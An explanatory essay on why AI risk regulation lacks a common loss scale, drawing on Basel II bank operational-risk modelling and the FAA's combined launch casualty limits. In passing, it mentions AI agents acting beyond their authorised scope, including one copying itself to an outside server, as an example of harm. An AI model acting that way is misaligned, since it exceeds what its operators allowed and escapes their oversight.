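# Risk-based AI requirements without a common scale of loss

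## What a common loss scale is and what it allows

Risk-based regulation requires more of a firm the more harm its activities could cause. A bank that makes riskier loans has to hold more capital, and the operator of a chemical plant beside a town has to spend more on safety than the operator of one in a desert. Such rules depend on measuring harm, and they work most smoothly when a single unit can measure every harm they cover. A defaulted loan, a fraud and a fire at a branch are very different events, but a bank can express the loss from each in dollars and add up the losses.

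A common loss scale is a single measure in which a regulator can express, add and compare every harm within a rule's scope. Artificial intelligence has no agreed scale of this kind. The harms people fear from the most capable systems include deaths in a biological attack, money lost to cybercrime, violations of rights, and software agents that act beyond what their operators authorised. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) defined intolerable risk broadly enough to include severe harm to public safety and human rights, inequality, economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". They also noted that there was no common definition or scale for deciding which risks count as intolerable.

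### Risk and the loss distribution

"Risk" has a narrower meaning in safety engineering than in business. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, a general guide for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be positive. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the safety definition. This definition is more useful for thinking about loss scales because it separates probability, which has a natural unit, from severity, which does not.

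Likelihood has a common scale, since a 1-in-100 yearly chance is the same chance whether the event is a flood or a cyberattack. Severity has no such scale, so somebody has to choose a measure for it, such as fatalities, injuries or economic damage. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three levels of precision for the measure: exact numbers, ranges (such as 10,000 to 100,000 fatalities) and plain words such as "severe".

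Multiplying how often an event happens by the harm it does gives an expected loss, which is an average over many years. Suppose a firm has a 90% chance of losing nothing next year, a 9% chance of losing $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million. Its expected loss is $1.09 million. A firm that loses exactly $1.09 million every year has the same expected loss but no chance of losing $100 million. Only the loss distribution, which gives the probability of each size of total loss over a period, usually a year, shows this difference. Rules meant to ensure that a firm survives a very bad year therefore need to use the distribution.

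Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, show what this might look like for AI. They treat risk as the product of how often someone starts an attack, the probability that the attack succeeds and the harm that follows. Experts give a best guess and a plausible range for each factor. A computer then repeatedly draws values from those ranges and multiplies them, which gives results such as "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages". The spread in that result reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average values but leaves out ordinary variation from year to year, so it is not quite a loss distribution in the sense above. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably understates risk where rare events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

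A loss distribution also places losses on a single axis, from small to large. In the cyber work, that axis is in US dollars. Murray and colleagues let the domain, a class of risk such as cyberattack or biological misuse, guide the choice of unit.

### Ordinal scales and ratio scales

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. On a scale of moderate, high and critical severity, for example, critical is worse than high, but the scale doesn't define how much worse. One can rank risks on such a scale, find the worst, or count how many are at each level, but adding the levels up is not meaningful, even if they are numbered. Suppose there are four tiers numbered 1 to 4. One company has a risk at tier 4 and a risk at tier 1, and a second company has two risks at tier 3. The totals are 5 and 6, so the second company looks worse. If the top tier is renumbered 10, which is just as legitimate because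 the order stays the same, the totals become 11 and 6, and the first company looks worse even though neither company has changed. Averaging tiers and multiplying a tier by a probability fail for the same reason.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful on it. Money and deaths are both measured on ratio scales. Only the size of the unit is arbitrary, and changing from dollars to cents multiplies every figure by 100, which leaves all comparisons unchanged. It is therefore valid to add, average and divide these figures, and to multiply them by probabilities.

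Deaths and dollars can each be measured on a ratio scale, but three deaths and $5 million cannot be added without an exchange rate between them. An exchange rate is the amount of one kind of harm that counts as equal to one unit of another, such as a number of dollars per death. A common loss scale is a ratio scale together with an exchange rate for every kind of harm in scope.

A ranking of interventions can still be useful. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, that two risk models can disagree widely about annual damage yet rank three interventions in the same order. They consider that agreement a good sign, and it may be enough for choosing a single intervention. But a regulator cannot learn from the ranking alone whether the best intervention is worth its price, or whether it would do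 more good than the other two combined.

### The four operations

Four things that risk-based rules commonly do need a common loss scale as soon as more than one kind of harm is in play.

Total risk is the sum, over all domains, of event frequency times harm per event times the exchange rate into the common unit. If a domain has no exchange rate, its harms can't be included. A regulator can still add up the other domains, but the result covers only the harms that can be converted.

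**Granting diversification credit.** A diversification credit reduces a total requirement because separate risks are unlikely to strike together, as in bank capital rules. Suppose two unrelated risks each have a 1-in-100 yearly chance of costing $100 million, and a rule requires enough money to cover losses in 99.5% of years. Separately, the risks require $100 million each, or $200 million in total. But both strike in only one year in 10,000, so $100 million covers the pair in 99.99% of years, and the credit is the other $100 million. This calculation depends on the combined loss in a given year, which can't be computed without a common scale if one risk is measured in dollars and the other in lives.

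A capital requirement, fee or premium that rises in proportion to risk needs a scale with a zero point, on which "twice as risky" has a meaning. Risk tiers can support a schedule with one fee per tier, but they don't determine how much the fee should rise from one tier to the next, so whoever writes the schedule has to decide that.

**Comparing mitigations.** A rule may call for comparing safeguards by how much harm they avert per dollar. This takes no exchange rate if the safeguards reduce the same harm, so two vaccines can be ranked by lives saved per dollar. An exchange rate is needed to compare safeguards against different harms, such as screening synthetic DNA orders and hardening hospital computers against ransomware. Koessler and colleagues list such comparisons among the main advantages of measuring risk directly, because a shared unit for cyber and biological risks would let a company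 hold both to the same level and allocate its safety spending consistently. They add that this benefit comes from the shared unit and doesn't depend on a formal limit on risk.

### An example developer

The example below illustrates these points with an imaginary developer and invented figures, which are not estimates for any real company.

| Domain | How often | Harm per event | Yearly average |
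|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 1 chance in 10,000 a year | 10,000 deaths | 1 expected death |
| Cyberattack | 1 chance in 100 a year | $2 billion in damage | $20 million |
| Agents acting outside their authorised scope | 40 incidents a year | no agreed value in deaths or dollars | 40 incidents |

The biological and cyber rows use different ratio scales. The agent row is a count of incidents, so 40 is twice 20. But the count is a poor measure of harm, because an agent that opens a file it should have left alone and an agent that copies itself to an outside server would each add one.

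### Three obstacles that people often confuse

When someone objects that AI risks "cannot be quantified", the complaint may be about any of three things.

One difficulty is that the probabilities are unknown. The example assumes a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the biological attack. In reality, there are few past incidents to learn from, engineers understand little about why AI systems fail, and, as Koessler and colleagues observe, companies know about the systems while governments know about the attackers. This difficulty would be just as great if every harm were financial. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts its cyber calculation from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide cybercrime damage a year, but the 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, a tenfold range.

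People also dispute the exchange rates between kinds of loss, and the standard example is deaths and dollars. Governments put a dollar figure on a death, the value of a statistical life, when they weigh safety measures, so a conversion is available. But Koessler and colleagues list the value of a human life among the "thorny normative judgments" that a limit on risk involves, along with the weight due to future generations and to the environment. They think it will be harder for a society to agree on these judgments than for one person to make them, and they point out that companies already make them implicitly each time they release a model.

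Anterola and colleagues faced the same dispute and avoided it. They express cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties because, they say, a dollar conversion would add a "contestable" parameter. They connect the two using SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that defines a catastrophe as, roughly, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. They claim this makes their measure of expected harm common to both domains. That seems too strong, because the law sets a separate threshold for each harm and gives no way to combine 30 deaths with $600 million in damage.

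The remaining obstacle is that some harms may have no exchange rate at all. Nobody has a figure to defend for the 40 agent incidents, unlike in a dispute over whether the right figure is $5 million or $15 million. Possibly no figure would be correct, in which case philosophers would call the values incommensurable. A more hopeful reading is that the measure does not exist yet. Koessler and colleagues lean toward this reading on discrimination, disinformation and societal disruption. They say that regulators and companies should not neglect these harms just because they are hard to measure, but will have to develop suitable metrics first. The distinction matters in practice because research can solve the problem only if the measure is merely missing.

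Only disputed and missing exchange rates are problems with the scale itself. A perfect forecaster could remove uncertainty about probabilities by giving the exact frequency and consequences of every AI accident next year, but the example developer would still have deaths, dollars and incidents in separate rows. Conversely, if everyone agreed on a price for a death and a price for an agent incident, they would still not know whether the chance of a biological attack was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Better forecasting therefore cannot supply a missing scale, and doubts about pricing a life are not a reason against estimating the risk within a single domain.

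### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Companies and regulators have had to set thresholds for AI in the meantime, and in 2024 Koessler and colleagues sorted those thresholds by what they measure.

A compute threshold is set on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order required reporting for models above 10²⁶ until the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. A capability threshold requires safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability in one domain, such as being able to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies based on capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In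 US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

Compute, capability and risk are progressively harder to measure, but they track harm more closely. Anyone with the training records can calculate compute, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Capability is in turn an imperfect guide to risk, which also depends on who gets access and how well the victims can defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended a different use for each type of threshold. Compute thresholds should serve as a first filter, and capability thresholds should trigger safeguards. Risk thresholds, the best in principle, should help to set the capability thresholds but should not dictate decisions until risk estimates improve.

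Compute thresholds don't need a unit of loss, and capability thresholds don't need one that applies across domains. Risk thresholds need a unit of severity, but each type of harm can have its own, because Koessler and colleagues allow separate limits for fatalities and economic damage. Separate limits alone can't show whether a company is equally strict about both.

### How far risk estimation has come since 2024

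Capability remains central. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what systems can do, without setting a fixed threshold for training compute.

 Company frameworks, as Murray and colleagues noted in December 2025, still measured what models could do and did not measure the risk.

Estimation has nonetheless progressed, most of all for cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues first estimate the damage that attackers do without AI. They then ask specialists how each factor in that estimate would change if attackers had a model able to solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder. Building a single risk model can take people who know both AI and the domain up to a month of part-time work. As a check, the team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities that one cybersecurity reviewer was to examine, and he objected to all three. This is modest evidence that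 the numbers are not arbitrary, but it does not establish that they are accurate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) describes what is needed to replace verbal thresholds with numerical ones, beginning with scenarios that connect an impact within a domain to a harm in the world, such as automated attacks to larger economic losses.

By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had estimated that a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion a year in additional cyber harm if the public could use it freely. They describe their inputs as their own illustrative priors. The estimate is proportional to the $500 billion baseline, so the ends of the baseline's confidence interval would give about $14 billion and $136 billion. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help, which raises the estimate. They gave no figure for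 biological attack because they judged the evidence too thin to support one.

Jackson and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use it. Modellers of AI catastrophe cannot check their predictions against past events, as flood modellers can, because the events have not happened. Most risk models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their outputs may be lower bounds, which are better suited to comparing safeguards than to assuring safety. Most also assume that their parameters are independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. Dropping the assumption takes much more work, since ten parameters have 45 possible pairwise correlations. Loss of control is even harder to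 model than cyberattack because it lacks historical analogues. Jackson and colleagues consider existing assessment practice insufficient for several tasks, including comparing risks across domains.

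## How banks added up operational risk in money

Bank regulators have long had a common unit, money, that AI regulators lack. In 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body whose capital standards national regulators write into their own rules, published a framework called Basel II. It required banks to hold capital, meaning shareholders' funds that absorb losses before depositors do, against operational risk as well as bad loans and falling markets. Better Regulation's *V. Operational Risk*, which reproduces the Basel II chapter, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes fines and legal settlements but excludes damage to a bank's reputation.

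Operational risk includes a trader hiding his losses, a clerk paying the wrong account, a flood wrecking a branch, and a court awarding damages to employees who suffered discrimination. Banks could add up such different events because Basel II counted only what each one cost the bank. If a fire killed a member of staff, the bank recorded the repair bill and the compensation, and did not have to decide what the death was worth. Courts and insurers had in effect already converted such harms into money, and harm that never led to a payment did not count.

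Basel II offered three ways to measure operational risk. Under the simplest, the Basic Indicator Approach, a bank held capital equal to 15% of its gross income. The Standardised Approach applied a rate between 12% and 18% to the income of each business line. The Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA) let a bank calculate its capital requirement with its own statistical model. To use the AMA, a bank had to satisfy its supervisor that its directors were actively involved, that its system was conceptually sound and that it had enough resources to run the system.

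### From single losses to the worst year in a thousand

Banks first sorted their losses by business line and type of event. Basel II lists eight business lines: corporate finance, trading and sales, retail banking, commercial banking, payment and settlement, agency services, asset management and retail brokerage. It lists seven types of event: internal fraud, external fraud, employment practices and workplace safety, improper dealings with clients, damage to physical assets, system failures, and errors in processing transactions. Together they form a grid of 56 cells. In the early years the industry had no standard method for collecting the data to fill the grid, according to The Global Treasurer's *Operational Risk* (2005).

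Banks had to map their losses to the grid, but they could choose how many categories to use in their models. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) covers 42 banks that had approval for the approach or were serious candidates for it. Nearly half used 20 categories or fewer, one put all its losses into a single category, and four used more than 1,000. The steps below apply to any of these categories, called cells here.

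For each cell, the bank first estimated frequency, the number of losses in a year. Of the 42 banks, 39 used the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. The bank then estimated severity, the size of a single loss. Methods for estimating severity varied much more, and some banks fitted one curve to ordinary losses and another to the largest.

A computer then simulated a large number of years. For each year, it drew a number of losses from the frequency distribution, drew a size for each loss from the severity distribution, and added the sizes together. The yearly totals form a loss distribution for the cell. If the computer simulated a million years, the 1,000th-largest total marks the 99.9% value-at-risk, the loss that the bank should exceed in only one year in a thousand. Basel II did not prescribe this method, but it required a standard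 of soundness comparable to the 99.9th percentile over one year. US Federal Reserve guidance also uses the 99.9th percentile of the estimated distribution to measure a bank's exposure.

A 99.9% figure is a yearly loss that a bank expects to exceed about once in a thousand years, and no bank has records that long. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) drew on 119 banks, each of which the Committee had asked for at least three years of losses. They submitted 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion, and the largest 20 accounted for 29.5% of the money. The median bank had no loss of €10 million or more in its own records, so most banks' records lacked the large losses that matter most for a 99.9% figure.

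Banks filled the gap with scenarios, in which their own specialists estimated how often a disaster might happen and what it would cost. At the median bank, 93.8% of the entries above €10 million were scenarios and the rest were actual losses. Among the banks that fed scenarios directly into their models, scenarios contributed a median of 55% of capital. Much of what looked like a statistical result therefore came from expert judgement.

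The choice of severity curve matters as much as the data. Suppose a cell has two losses a year above €100,000, and their sizes follow a Pareto distribution. The chance that such a loss exceeds x is (100,000/x)^a, where a is the tail index. A lower index makes very large losses more likely. With tails this heavy, a terrible year is nearly always the result of one enormous loss. A thousand years would bring 2,000 losses, so the 99.9% figure is roughly the size that one loss in 2,000 exceeds, which is €100,000 × 2,000^(1/a). That is about €16 million for an index of 1.5, €44 million for 1.25 and €200 million for 1.

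Suppose the bank had kept perfect records for 25 years and had estimated an index of 1.25 from its 50 losses. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.9 to 1.6. The bank would need about €12 million of capital for the cell if the index were 1.6, and more than €450 million if it were 0.9.

### Adding the cells together

Because each cell's charge is an amount of money, a bank can add them. The plain sum is the right total if every cell has its 1-in-1,000 year at the same time. Basel II made this the default: "Risk measures for different operational risk estimates must be added". A supervisor could let a bank claim a diversification credit by using its own estimates of correlation, but only if the bank showed that its method was sound, was applied with integrity, and allowed for the uncertainty in the estimates, particularly in periods of stress. The bank also had to validate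 its assumptions.

The best-known way to calculate such a credit is the square-root formula. It takes the square of each charge, adds twice the product of each pair of charges multiplied by their correlation, and takes the square root of the total:

Total = √(sum of Kᵢ² + 2 × sum over pairs of ρᵢⱼKᵢKⱼ)

Here Kᵢ is the charge for cell i and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between cells i and j. For three charges of 100 with the same correlation ρ between each pair, this comes to √(30,000 + 60,000ρ).

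| Correlation | Total charge | Credit against the plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 245 | about 55 |
| 0 | about 173 | about 127 |

The formula is exact only if the losses jointly follow a normal distribution or another from the elliptical family, and each charge measures the loss above the average. Operational losses, by contrast, have a lopsided distribution, because most years cost a bank little and a few cost it a great deal, and a single correlation gives little information about whether the worst years coincide.

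Only 17% of the 42 banks used a correlation matrix. The most common tool, used by 43%, was a copula, a function that joins separate loss distributions into one and determines how likely large losses are to occur together. Most of these banks chose the Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, if one cell has a loss so large that it is expected only once in 1,000 years, the chance that another cell does too in the same year is only about 5%, and this chance falls towards zero for rarer losses. The Basel Committee warned that the Gaussian copula might understate the probability of joint extreme events.

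The correlations were often guesses. The most common source was expert judgement, used by 40% of banks, followed by the banks' own loss data, used by 36%. A further 29% did not model dependence, including six of the seven Japanese banks. The Committee had found in 2006 that most banks had not stress-tested their correlation assumptions or developed a defensible method to support them.

Banks that modelled dependence typically assumed little of it, and their assumptions were much closer to independence than to the rule's default of simple addition. In the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise, modelling dependence raised the typical bank's capital by only 8.3% compared with full independence. By the square-root formula, ten equal, independent charges of 100 need about 316 in capital rather than 1,000, and an 8.3% increase would take that to about 342. Real cells are unequal and have heavier tails,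 so actual diversification credits would have been smaller than this example suggests.

Banks could also get a credit without asking for one, by merging several cells into one. Models generally assume that losses within a cell are independent, so a bank no longer had to justify a correlation between the cells it had merged. Three cells with charges of 100 would need 300 under simple addition, but the merged cell might need something closer to 173. In a 2009 review, the Basel Committee observed that coarse models tend to produce lower capital because they implicitly assume zero correlation, and that banks using them should have to defend the choice. The Committee's *Operational Risk* (2011), published that June, set out supervisory guidelines for the approach as part of an effort to draw banks towards a narrower range of practice.

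### When separate risks need more capital than their sum

Simple addition can give too low a total when losses have extremely heavy tails, even though it never gives less than the square-root formula. Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, raised this problem for the models that banks were then building.

It arises when losses have an infinite mean. In a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less, large losses are so frequent for their size that the average never settles. As records accumulate, an occasional loss is big enough to raise the average again, and this continues without limit.

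Two independent annual losses with a tail index of 0.5, measured in units of the smallest possible loss, each exceed x with probability 1/√x. Each has a 99.9% value-at-risk of 1 million, so the plain sum is 2 million. But because either loss could be very large, the total exceeds 2 million more often than 1 year in 1,000. To find the value-at-risk of the total, the bank needs a size that each loss exceeds with a probability of about 1 in 2,000. With an index of 0.5, halving the probability quadruples the size, so the value-at-risk of the total is about 4 million, twice the plain sum.

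In the far tail, n equal, independent Pareto losses need about n^(1/a) times the charge for one, where a is the tail index. For three charges of 100, the total is about 173 if the index is 2, which happens to match the square-root formula at zero correlation. It is about 300 if the index is 1 and about 900 if the index is 0.5. If the three losses always struck together, the total would be 300 whatever the index. So with an index of 0.5, a bank needs three times as much capital for independent risks as for perfectly dependent ones. The Committee acknowledged in a footnote to its 2009 review that higher correlation may not mean higher capital when distributions have infinite means.

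Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) cite data analyses in which the best-fitting models for many catastrophic losses do not have finite means, and *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) describes these models as especially useful for catastrophic and operational risks. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2025) extends the result beyond value-at-risk. It shows that, for a class of losses that includes infinite-mean Pareto distributions, anyone using a well-defined risk measure that rises with losses would prefer not to diversify.

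A bank cannot lose an infinite amount, so its real loss distribution must have an upper limit and a finite average. But if that limit is far above the 1-in-1,000-year loss, it hardly changes value-at-risk at 99.9%, which does not depend on the size of losses beyond that point.

A better reason for doubt is that the index is hard to estimate. The 50 losses in the earlier example were compatible with an index of either 0.9 or 1.6. At 0.9, a bank combining several such cells needs more capital than the sum of their separate requirements, and at 1.6 it needs less. Even after 25 years of perfect records, the bank would not know which case applied.

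### The replacement

By the time of the 2008 exercise, there were signs that supervisors could not easily compare the capital figures the models produced. Banks using the AMA held operational risk capital equal to a median of 10.8% of gross income, against 12.8% for other banks, although the AMA banks had more large losses for their size. For each loss above €100,000 in a year, they held €16.9 million in capital and the others €28.9 million. The Basel Committee suggested that some of the gap reflected the AMA banks' larger size and better loss records, but it concluded in its review of practice that the variety of methods raised many issues about the consistency and reliability of the estimates.

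The Committee proposed in March 2016 to withdraw the approach. Its main reasons were that the models were complex and that banks used such different methods that their results were hard to compare. It thought these problems had weakened confidence in capital ratios generally. The final standard of December 2017 replaced all three Basel II methods with a single formula, which was due to apply from January 2022 but was later postponed by a year.

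The new formula starts from the business indicator, a measure of a bank's income from interest, services and financial trading, averaged over three years. The charge is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €5 billion would start from a charge of €720 million.

A multiplier then adjusts this charge for the bank's past losses. The bank divides 15 times its average yearly operational loss over the past ten years by the charge from the first step. If the ratio is r, the multiplier is ln(e − 1 + r^0.8), where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. A ratio of 1 leaves the charge unchanged. If the example bank had lost an average of €96 million a year, its ratio would be 2 and its capital would rise by 24%, to about €894 million. With no losses, its capital would fall to about €390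 million. The formula deliberately limits the effect of past losses, and national supervisors may remove that effect entirely by fixing the multiplier at 1, as the EU and the UK chose to do.

The replacement has no cells, correlations or simulated years, and it does not estimate a 1-in-1,000 loss for the individual bank. It assumes that operational risk grows somewhat faster than income and that past losses partly predict future ones. Two banks with the same income and the same loss record get the same charge even if one has far better controls. The Committee gave up sensitivity to each bank's actual risk so that supervisors could check and compare the figures.

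The United States has not completed the change. Its largest banks still use their own models to calculate operational risk in one of two parallel calculations of required capital. Federal banking agencies proposed in 2023 to replace those models with a version of the Committee's formula, as part of a much wider plan. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve withdrew that plan and published a new three-part proposal with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

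Schroeder reported for Reuters, in *Pourquoi les banques de Wall Street souhaitent que les démocrates soutiennent leur plan d'allègement des exigences de fonds propres*, that the new proposal would cut large banks' capital by about 4.8%, whereas the 2023 plan would have raised it by 20%. Those figures cover all the risks that banks hold capital against, not only operational risk. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 plan and remains on the Federal Reserve's board, opposed the new one, arguing that it would increase systemic risk.

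In November 2026 the Federal Reserve asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the bank capital rules as premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). On 1 December its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a vote to finalise them that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*).

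Measuring losses in money let banks add them up. The AMA's problems arose because banks could not establish how large their rarest losses might be or how often those losses would coincide. AI developers would have the same two problems even with an agreed monetary value for every harm.

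## Adding AI risks across domains

European law already requires AI developers to judge their total risk, but it gives them no unit for adding it up, whereas banks could use money. For the most capable models, the requirement is in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, they define criteria for each systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models, and justify why those criteria ensure that each risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. If a developer does not find the risks acceptable, it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary, until it has reduced them.

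The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9(5) requires the supplier to judge that both the risk left over from each hazard and "the overall residual risk" are acceptable (European Commission, *Article 9*). VDE, a German engineering association, points out that a supplier that finds the overall risk unacceptable may not put the system on the market.

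Neither provision includes a method for adding risks across domains. Measure 3.4 of the code lets a developer express a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or in numbers. Its examples range from "critical" to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. A developer could therefore rate biological risk "critical", estimate cyber risk in euros, and have no way to combine the two. The criteria are mostly tiers of model capability, set separately for each risk, and these tiers cannot be added either.

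The code's wording also allows "overall" to mean very little. Developers apply their criteria to each risk to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, so a developer could conclude that the overall risk is acceptable because each risk passed. Ten risks just under their limits would then count as no worse than one risk just under its limit and nine negligible ones. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) paraphrases the duty as covering "individual and aggregate systemic risks", which suggests a sum, but gives no formula. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so regulators have had little time to settle the question in practice.

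Attempts to turn these duties into working documents leave the same gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for developers called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In it, an imaginary developer assesses cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. A model reaches the cyber tier if it has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. It reaches the chemical and biological tier if its guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Hours of expert work and numbers of deaths are different units, so they cannot be added to get an overall risk.

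The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting *AI Risk Management* (2026) for high-risk systems. The draft has separate clauses on setting criteria for overall residual risk and on evaluating it, but it leaves each company to decide what levels of risk are acceptable. It covers health, safety and fundamental rights, so a true total would require a common scale for injuries and violations of rights. The article *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable residual risk" through proportionality and the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. This principle can help a company decide when it has reduced a risk far enough, but it does not provide a way to add that risk to others.

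### From three limits to one for rocket launches

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, once limited the risk from each hazard separately, then replaced those limits with one limit on their sum. It measures risk in expected casualties, the average number of members of the public a launch would kill or seriously injure if it could be repeated many times. A figure of 30 in a million means an average of 30 casualties over a million such launches. The FAA estimates this number for falling debris, toxic releases and distant blast waves, which can injure people indoors with flying glass.

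The FAA explained the history of its limits in a proposal in the Federal Register (2014). In 1999 it adopted the US Air Force's limit of 30 in a million, at first only for debris. In 2000 it proposed applying the same figure to all three hazards combined. Commenters objected that this was too strict, and the FAA considered a higher combined limit. It called an assessment of total risk "an ideal approach" but gave up the idea because it had no historical data to justify a higher number.

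The FAA also doubted that the three estimates could be added together. Each rested on its own cautious assumptions. It is cautious to assume that everyone is indoors near glass for a blast, but that some people are outside for a toxic cloud. The hazards also injure people in different ways. In 2006 the FAA therefore gave each hazard its own limit of 30 in a million, which raised the total allowed from the 30 in its original proposal to 90.

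The 2014 proposal gave an example of the result. A rocket with a risk of 30 from each of three hazards could fly with a total risk of 90. A rocket with a risk of 31 from debris and none from the other two hazards could not fly, although it would be expected to hurt about a third as many people.

By then the Air Force and NASA had both moved to a combined limit of 100 in a million. The Air Force did so in 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under the old limit. Meanwhile, every commercial mission to the International Space Station had needed a waiver from the FAA's limits.

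The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016) shows a separate limit blocking a launch whose total was acceptable. In December 2015 SpaceX planned to fly the first stage of a Falcon 9 back to Cape Canaveral instead of dropping it in the ocean. The Air Force put the risk at 118 in a million, assuming the base's daytime population and the worst December weather in its files. Evacuating visitors, journalists and other non-essential people would cut that to as low as 86. Almost all of it came from debris:

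| Source of debris | Expected casualties per million launches |
|---|---|
| Ascent and return of the first stage | 76 |
| Flight over Europe | 7 |
| Disposal of the upper stage in the Pacific | less than 3 |

The debris risk was nearly three times the limit of 30, but the total risk was below 90, the level a launch would reach with all three hazards at the limit. The FAA waived the debris limit on condition that the total stayed within 100 and the other two hazards each stayed within 30.

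Later in 2016, the FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) set a general limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, on the total risk from the three hazards. The agency reasoned that Congress had authorised it to regulate only as far as safety required, and that the Air Force and NASA had found no reason for a stricter limit. No commenter opposed combining the hazards under one limit.

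The dispute was about rounding. The FAA expressed the new limit to one significant digit, so an estimate of 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. ACTA, a firm that had developed a launch-risk analysis tool, objected that this put the effective limit 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to mean anything. For a new rocket with two successful flights, one approved method gives a failure probability of 0.28, and there is about a 20% chance that the true probability is at least twice that. But the true risk could be higher or lower than the estimate, so this uncertainty does not explain why a launch with an estimate above 1 in 10,000 should pass. Under the new rule, the Falcon 9 flight would have met the combined limit with its estimate of 118 in a million, before anybody left the base.

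The FAA expected the change to make 38 waivers unnecessary between 2016 and 2025, saving $8.3 million to $16.7 million. Each waiver would have cost the applicant about $137,000 to $195,000 in engineers' time and the FAA about $81,000 to $244,000 in staff time. The estimate is rough, since the 2014 proposal had put the savings at $0.3 million to $1 million. The FAA attributed the savings to launches with totals between 90 and 149 in a million, although the Falcon 9 had needed a waiver with a total of 86 in a million.

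### What expected casualties could and could not add

The FAA could add the three hazards because it measured all of them in expected casualties. The agency counts an injury only if it reaches level 3, "serious", on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a six-level scale that emergency medical staff use. A person with such an injury counts as one casualty whether debris, gas or glass caused it, which answered the agency's earlier worry about comparing injuries. The definition also gives a death the same weight as a serious injury that the victim survives, since each counts as one casualty.

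A shared unit was necessary for the change but not sufficient. In 2006, the FAA was already estimating all three hazards in expected casualties, yet it chose separate limits. It lacked confidence in a higher total limit until the Air Force and NASA had adopted one.

The unit also did not determine which risks should be added together. The FAA had originally kept launch and reentry under one limit of 30 in a million, because two limits would have allowed a total of 60 in a million. In 2016, in the same rule that merged three hazards, it gave launch and reentry their own limits of 1 in 10,000 each. It argued that they were separate events, and that a single limit made the reentry calculation depend on the chance that the launch would fail.

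The FAA leaves harms other than casualties out of the sum. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, as in force in August 2026 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still has the combined casualty limit. It also protects "critical assets", which federal agencies identify because they own or depend on them. A launch may have no more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of disabling any one of these assets, or 1 in 10,000 for a critical payload. The FAA does not convert a disabled asset into casualties, and it applies the limit to each asset separately.

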